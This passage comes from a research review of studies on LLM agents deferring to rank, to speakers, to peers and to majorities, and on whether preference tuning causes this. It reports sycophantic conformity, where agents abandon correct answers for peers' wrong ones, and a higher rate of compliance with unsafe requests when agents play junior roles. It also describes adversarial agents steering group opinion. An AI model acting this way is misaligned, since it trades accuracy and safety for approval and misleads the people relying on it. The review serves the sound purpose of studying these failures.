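*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) examined rank more closely and also compared SFT models with DPO models. Pairs of agents played roles such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. One agent tried to change the other's mind about a topic related to their roles, and GPT-5 judged whether it succeeded.

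In all six main models, senior agents persuaded junior ones 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often than junior agents persuaded senior ones. Junior agents also complied with unsafe requests 2.0 to 3.7 points more often. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* says that AI agents "seem to obey authority". That is strong wording for such small differences, and even the most persuasive senior agents succeeded only 31 per cent of the time.

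The table gives the rates of successful persuasion for the SFT and DPO models, in per cent.

| Model | Junior persuader | Senior persuader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 23.3 | 26.7 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 22.6 | 26.4 | 3.8 |
| Olmo 2 32B, SFT | 19.4 | 22.1 | 2.7 |
| Olmo 2 32B, DPO | 18.9 | 21.8 | 2.9 |

The effect of rank was nearly the same after DPO, and the overall rate of persuasion fell slightly, so there is no sign that DPO made these models defer more. This is some of the most relevant evidence on preference tuning because it comes from conversations between agents.

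However, the experiment could easily miss a small effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, Vijjini and colleagues report a difference between senior and junior persuaders of 5.9 points in one set of results and 4.7 in another, so a change of one point after DPO would be hard to distinguish from noise. Each model presumably also played both persuader and target, so if DPO made a model both less persuasive and easier to persuade, the two changes could cancel out.

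They attribute the effect of rank mainly to pretraining and the conversation itself, but they tested no base models, so the effect could equally have come from SFT. The prompts also assigned each agent a role. A model that defers while playing a junior employee may be acting the part well, which is little evidence of how it would treat a senior agent if it had no assigned role.

### People and machines

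If models had learned to seek approval from people, they might accept a claim more readily from a person than from a machine. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, first tested whether having a speaker at all makes a difference. In one version of their prompt, the model reads a claim and judges whether the statement is correct. In the other, Speaker 1 asks a question, Speaker 2 answers with the same claim, and the model judges whether Speaker 2 is correct. Their score is equivalent to

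(rise in true claims accepted) + (rise in false claims accepted),

measured in percentage points from the first version to the second. A score of 30 therefore means that the model accepts claims about 15 points more often, on average, when they come from a speaker.

The scores were 33.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, 29.5 for Gemma-3-12B, 9.0 for GPT-4o-mini and −1.1 for GPT-4o. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the models accepted more true claims as well as more false ones. GPT-4o's average was near zero, but its scores ranged from −53 on graduate-level science to +58 on personal disputes from Reddit.

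Some of the difference may come from the wording. The version without a speaker states that "the correct answer" is a particular phrase, which is a stronger claim than giving the phrase as an answer. For example, one question asks what archaeologists spend most of their time doing. A strict judge might deny that "digging" is *the* correct answer, but still count a person who answered "digging" as right enough.

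A further test on GPT-4o-mini avoids this problem by changing only the speakers' labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the score was 28.0 with numbered speakers, 29.5 when "User" gave the answer and 11.8 when "LLM" did. The score was still positive with the "LLM" label, although Rabbani and colleagues describe the drop as a swing from deference to scepticism. Compared with claims that had no speaker, GPT-4o-mini accepted claims from an LLM about 6 points more often and claims from a numbered speaker about 14 points more often.

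They suggest that models treat disagreeing with people as worse than disagreeing with machines. This fits approval-seeking, but GPT-4o-mini would also respond this way if it treated language models as less reliable than people. The "User" in the transcript also isn't the person asking for the verdict, so the test doesn't show whether the model tries to please its actual user. Bajaj and Tiganj's models tended to side with another model over a friend, so a preference for people isn't universal.

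Rabbani and colleagues also used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to judge a claim the same way whether or not it was attributed to a speaker. Its score fell from 33.8 to 23.8 on their nine standard datasets, but most of this improvement disappeared when they included the Reddit disputes. As in Blank and colleagues' experiments, the effect of preference tuning on deference depends on which responses are rewarded.

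### Judging agents by what they write

Agents in a real system may be identified only by a name or number, so a model can judge their expertise only from what they write. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a representative agent make a final decision after reading answers and reasons from five numbered peers. The number of peers instructed to argue for a wrong answer varied from zero to five.

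Most of the models tested coped with one or two such opponents but became much less accurate with three. With five opponents, Gemma-3-12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time. The same pattern appeared in o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The prompt encouraged deference, though, by telling the representative to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents".

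More capable opponents generally reduced accuracy more. Qwen2.5-7B lost more accuracy against three Qwen2.5-14B opponents than against three copies of itself. Ko and colleagues call this an effect of perceived expertise, but the larger model may simply have written better arguments. In several tasks, Qwen2.5-14B misled the Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable. Neither status nor reliability explains this well. Arguments in a familiar style may have swayed the Qwen models more.

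With a single opponent, lengthening its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs reduced accuracy in most tasks. On questions about social groups, Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points when the text contained the answer, but almost none when it didn't and the right answer was "unknown". We would expect the opposite from a careful reader, who should be hardest to mislead when the answer is in the text.

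Ko and colleagues also told three opponents to present themselves as credible experts. This did not lower Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy any further, but it did lower Qwen2.5-14B's in all four groups of exam subjects. Instructing the opponents to use logic and evidence had a similar effect. Since the expertise was invented, the result for expert opponents suggests that the larger model gave some weight to a claim any agent could make.

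Even the layout of the peers' answers can affect whether a model switches its own. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini switched more often when the prompt listed the peers who disagreed with it before those who agreed. On factual questions, its switching also followed the balance of opinion more closely when the prompt gave percentages than when it listed each peer's answer. The correlation between switching and the lead of agreeing over disagreeing peers was −0.37 with percentages and −0.14 with the list. A model that weighed the evidence well would respond the same way to both formats, at least when both gave the same number of peers.

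### Setting rank against accuracy

Imitation and evidence updating both predict deference to experts, so a better test would make the higher-ranked speaker the less accurate one. For example, on yes-or-no questions, the prompt could describe a senior professor who answered 20 of the last 100 similar questions correctly and a first-year student who answered 80 correctly.

If those records are a good guide, then by Bayes' rule a model should multiply the odds of the student's answer by four (0.8 / 0.2). It should divide the odds of the professor's answer by four, because on a yes-or-no question, an answer from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer. A model that still moved towards the professor's answer would be following the title or ignoring the record. Researchers could tell which by giving the same record to a source with no title.

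The test would also need human participants, since people consider track records too. If people still trusted the failing professor and the model trusted him or her equally, imitation would be the more likely explanation. To test for approval-seeking, the user could state an opinion that conflicts with the student's answer while admitting to knowing nothing about the subject. A model that updates on evidence should follow the student, whereas one that seeks approval should lean towards the user.

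None of the five studies of source effects above used a base model or tested a speaker's rank against a record of accuracy. Yao and colleagues did test base models, which already ranked a user, a professor and a stranger much as the released models did, so that order probably doesn't come from preference tuning. But a professor is both senior and likely to be right, so the result fits imitation and evidence updating equally well.

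## Debates and large groups of agents

In most experiments so far, the peers follow a script and only one model can change its answer. In a debate, every agent reads the others' answers and revises its own, so one agent's mistake can spread to the others and then look to that agent like the group's opinion. Several papers on debate name sycophancy as a reason agents agree. Of those discussed here, only one trains a model on preferences and compares agreement before and after, and its training rewarded consensus directly.

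### Debates that make groups less accurate

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, tests groups of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each agent first answers alone and gives its reasons. In each of two further rounds, it reads the other agents' responses and gives an updated answer. The table shows the percentage of the group's majority votes that were right before and after the debate, for five of the ten combinations.

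| Group | Common sense | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups, on MMLU in seven and on mathematics in four. The average change was −3.4 points on common-sense questions, −3.4 on MMLU and +0.3 on mathematics. Many of the individual changes are no larger than the sampling error, but chance is unlikely to explain why accuracy on common-sense questions fell in all ten groups.

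Agents that weigh each other's arguments might well do better on mathematics, where they can check the steps. But a debate can hardly settle one of the common-sense questions, about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, because the options include both "wearing out" and "falling apart".

The study has no condition in which agents revise their answers without reading anyone else's. Hao and colleagues found that models often change their answers when they reconsider alone, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that even unrelated text can make them less accurate. Some of the damage in these debates may therefore have little to do with the peers.

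Wynn, Satija and Hadfield describe sycophancy as "potentially due to RLHF" and ask whether it extends from users to other agents. To test this, they told the agents to maximize their total payoff, which would be 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. They borrowed the idea from political surveys, in which people give less partisan answers when they can earn money for correct ones. The payoff did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases such changes became more common.

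Paying survey respondents for accuracy works when they know a better answer than the one they would otherwise give. An agent persuaded by its peers already thinks it is giving the right answer, so the payoff gives it no reason to change its answer. An agent with a strong trained habit of agreeing might ignore the payoff too. The result therefore fits both evidence updating and preference tuning, and the study tested only finished assistants. Its standard prompt also tells agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", which encourages them to revise their answers regardless of how they were trained. The paper concludes that no single mechanism, such as sycophancy, fully explains why debates fail.

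### Agents instructed to agree

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. For example, a debater is sycophantic if it gives up a correct answer to agree with another debater's wrong one. They say the tendency probably comes from training data that rewards it, but they base this on earlier research about sycophancy toward users and do not test it.

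They instead controlled how agreeable the agents were with eight system prompts, ranging from level 1, a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to level 8, a "peacemaker" that maximizes agreement even if accuracy suffers. Debates between copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B went worst when all the debaters were highly agreeable, and best when the group combined peacemakers with troublemakers. When a judge made the final decision, the judge's level had little effect.

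This advice is useful for designing debates. But a prompt told the agents to be agreeable, so the experiment shows how agreeable agents behave without testing what makes them agreeable.

Yao, Shang and colleagues also ran debates without these prompts. A single Qwen agent answered 66.5 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, two debating agents 66.6 per cent, and three 72.1 per cent. On common-sense questions, a two-agent debate lowered Qwen's accuracy from 85.5 to 83.6 per cent.

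The study's main measure of failure is the *disagreement collapse rate*. Among questions on which the agents first disagreed and at least one was right, this is the share on which they did not all end up right. For two Qwen agents on MMLU-Pro, the rate was 62.7 per cent. The measure counts failures from stubbornness as well as deference. Two agents that never changed their answers would score 100 per cent, because they would still disagree at the end.

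With three Qwen agents, the rate fell to 31.7 per cent, which the researchers interpret as resilience to sycophancy. The rate could also fall if the agents simply followed the majority, since they would then reach the right answer whenever two of the three started with it.

They score sycophancy itself by asking GPT-5-mini whether an agent reasoned independently or echoed the others. An agent that finds a peer's argument convincing will repeat some of it, so this score may also count persuasion as sycophancy. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) separately measures how much an agent says it agrees and whether its position changes. The distinction matters because preference tuning could teach a model to sound agreeable without making it more likely to change its answer.

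Agents can also conform without being told to. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents join a group conversation in which 80 per cent of the members privately oppose the position under discussion. The original prompt tells the dissenters that the others seem supportive and gives them the goal of fitting in. Without either part, between 52 and 92 per cent still conformed in public, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only from 64.2 to 53.3 per cent.

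The paper concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction. The result rules out those two instructions as the main cause, but any stage of training could have made the agents inclined to conform. Their estimates of how many others opposed the position were also 14 to 38 percentage points too low, so some may have gone along with a majority that they wrongly believed existed.

### Rewarding consensus

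*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses DPO to favour responses that support the consensus of a debate. All three agents agreed at the end of 13.4 per cent of debates before this training and 43.4 per cent after it.

Preference tuning can increase agreement between agents when developers reward agreement. This result provides little evidence about the effects of ordinary preference data, which compare responses for many other qualities. It also does not show that the agents deferred more, because training on majority answers could have taught each agent to give those answers from the start.

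Part of the increase may also come from formatting. The share of responses that a program could not read fell from 11 to 0.6 per cent. If 11 per cent of responses are unreadable at random, about 30 per cent of groups of three contain at least one unreadable response (1 − 0.89³) and so cannot be unanimous. Showing the model the same scripted peers before and after training would measure deference much more clearly.

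### Peers with a good or bad record

Agents that debate each other repeatedly also have a chance to learn whom to trust. Weng and colleagues test this with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 reasoning questions with scripted peers. In one version, the peers answer correctly in earlier rounds and then all give a wrong answer, while in another they answer wrongly at first and then all give the right one. Nobody tells the model whether the earlier answers were right, so it has to judge for itself.

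The table shows the percentage of questions each model got wrong in each condition, counting only the questions it got right alone.

| Model | Wrong peers, no record | Wrong peers, good record | Right peers, bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.1 | 54.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
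| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |

When wrong peers had answered correctly in earlier rounds, they were more persuasive to GPT-4o and to all four open models with at least 70 billion parameters, but less persuasive to the four smaller models. The larger models may have been updating on evidence, because a larger model is more likely to notice that the earlier answers were right. But Llama-3-70B seems to have needed very little evidence. The rate at which it followed wrong peers rose from 14.7 per cent with no earlier rounds to 33.9 per cent after one, and to only 44.4 per cent after five.

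Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but in the last column the peers give the right answer and the model moves away from it, which is the opposite of deference. A sensible reasoner would also distrust a group that had always been wrong, and might rule out its answer. Alternatively, the model may be continuing a transcript in which everyone answers wrongly. Researchers could test this by keeping the wrong answers in the earlier rounds and removing the peers from the last one.

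BenchForm covers only one version of each of 11 models, so it cannot show at which stage of training the larger ones learned to use a peer's record.

### Following a majority when there is no right answer

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, study groups of agents that choose between two arbitrary letters. Following the majority does not count as sycophancy here, because neither letter is correct and an agent gives up no accuracy by conforming.

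Half the agents start with one letter and half with the other. At each step, the program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of "all your friends" with the letter each one supports, and prompts it to choose a letter to support. The agents have no memory, and the list leaves out the agent's own current letter. The researchers also swap the two letters at random to cancel out any preference for one of them.

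Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

which means that its log-odds are 2βm. The researchers call β the *majority force*. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it always joins the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses that option 55 per cent of the time if β is 0.5, and 69 per cent of the time if β is 2.

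The group tends to settle where m = tanh(βm). When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a small lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. At β = 1.2, the group settles with about 83 per cent of agents on one side, and at β = 2 with about 98 per cent. Complete agreement also requires the last few agents to switch by chance. This happens quickly only if β is above roughly ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents. That threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

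In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as the group grew. The largest group that could readily agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. This limit tended to rise with a model's score on MMLU.

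AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the 2026 *Science Advances* version, states that all ten models tended to follow the majority. The preprint qualifies this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not fit the formula well and went somewhat against small majorities. Since GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a finished assistant, turning a model into an assistant does not always give it a strong majority force.

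### Capability or tuning

All ten models in the preprint are finished assistants, including the Llama, which is the Instruct version. The more capable models probably also differed in how their developers tuned them, so the link with MMLU scores could be due to capability, tuning or both.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) proposes that more capable models have a stronger majority force because they are better at seeing which side is ahead. It repeats the measurement with the same prompt on six models and finds that agents always follow a 75 to 25 per cent majority, whatever the group's size. Only narrow majorities become harder for them to detect in larger groups. However, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, so counting ability may not be the whole explanation.

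Copying could also contribute, because the prompt is a list of repeated letters followed by a request for another. A useful next step would be to compare the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 70B by measuring the probabilities of the two letters directly, so that the base model wouldn't have to follow the format instructions. If the base model's majority force were just as strong, later training would be unlikely to be its source.

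Because the task had no right answer, the experiment also provides limited evidence about ordinary deference. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up in which models also followed the majority on questions with right answers. The models judged simple images, such as which of two lines matched a third. Alone, they were always right, but they began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

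A group can also fail to agree even if its members follow the majority. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents on a network choose colours after seeing only their neighbours' choices. On one network, ChatGPT agents followed their neighbours well, but they all reached the same colour in only 18 of 30 runs. Different parts of a network can settle on different colours, and most agents then match their neighbours and have no reason to switch.

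In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number when none of them preferred a particular one. The agents often failed, especially in larger groups, mostly because the discussion stalled or ran out of time. A low rate of group agreement is therefore poor evidence that individual agents resist their peers.

### Groups that settle against their members' leanings

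De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the arbitrary letters with 100 pairs of opinions and tested nine models. Since models favour some opinions over others, the formula now includes a bias h:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The log-odds are now 2βm + 2βh, where the first term comes from the group and the second from the model's own leaning. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the opinion it favours 69 per cent of the time. But if enough agents start with the other opinion, the group can remain on that side, with about 94 per cent of agents holding that opinion despite their own leaning.

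Gemma 3 27B behaved in this way when it chose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification. Evenly divided groups moved towards self-identification, but when 90 per cent of the agents started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every group moved to renewable energy regardless of where it started.

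The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion. Adding 35 of them to 50 ordinary agents moved the group to the opposite side on the gender question, and the group stayed there after they left. Thirty-five is not a small number relative to 50, although the abstract's warning is about "small numbers of adversarial agents".

Group size can also matter. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between agents can strengthen, create or reverse a bias, and that these effects do not simply increase in proportion to group size. Results from an experiment with three peers may therefore not hold for a population of hundreds.

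None of this shows that preference tuning caused the majority force. But DPO might make a model follow the group more closely while also strengthening its own opinion, and a switching rate combines these two changes. Estimating β and h for an SFT checkpoint and for the DPO checkpoint trained from it would separate them. The terms 2βm and 2βh play much the same roles as the push and the gap in the earlier study of users' suggestions.

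### Agreement between models that never meet

Models can also agree without influencing each other. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each and always in a fresh conversation. No model saw another's answer, yet 95 per cent of the trees named were oaks. Even when asked only to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

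People agree with one another much less than models do. In 20 categories for which researchers had previously collected people's answers, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69 per cent of the models' answers, but only 36 per cent of people's first responses. If five agents each independently said "oak" 95 per cent of the time, all five would say it 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). An observer who saw only their final answers could easily mistake this agreement for conformity.

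To measure how unusual an answer is, Parikh uses

−log₂ p,

where p is the answer's share of all the other models' answers, with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. A model's score is the average over its answers, in bits. A lower score means that it gives more typical answers. The table shows how the score changed through training in three open models.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
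|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

In Olmo 3.1 32B, the score fell from 5.88 bits at the base checkpoint to 2.44 bits at the SFT checkpoint, which is 92 per cent of the total fall. A score of 5.88 bits corresponds to an answer that makes up about 1.7 per cent of the other models' answers, and 2.44 bits to about 18 per cent. DPO made the answers of both Olmo models slightly more typical and those of Tülu 3 slightly less typical.

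These figures exaggerate the effect of SFT, because a base model may continue the prompt without answering the question. Parikh also compared the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to the most popular answers. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT left this figure at 68 per cent but raised the favourite's share of those answers' total probability from 44 to 58 per cent. The shared preferences seem to come largely from pretraining, and SFT makes the model express them more consistently.

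The result shows how training could increase agreement in a group without making any agent more deferential, although models may share fewer mistakes on factual questions than they share favourite words when naming a tree. In both Olmo models, DPO further narrowed the range of answers that the model gave on its own. A study of deference at different training stages should therefore have each checkpoint answer every question alone as many times as it does in the debate, and attribute to the peers only the agreement beyond that found among the solo answers.
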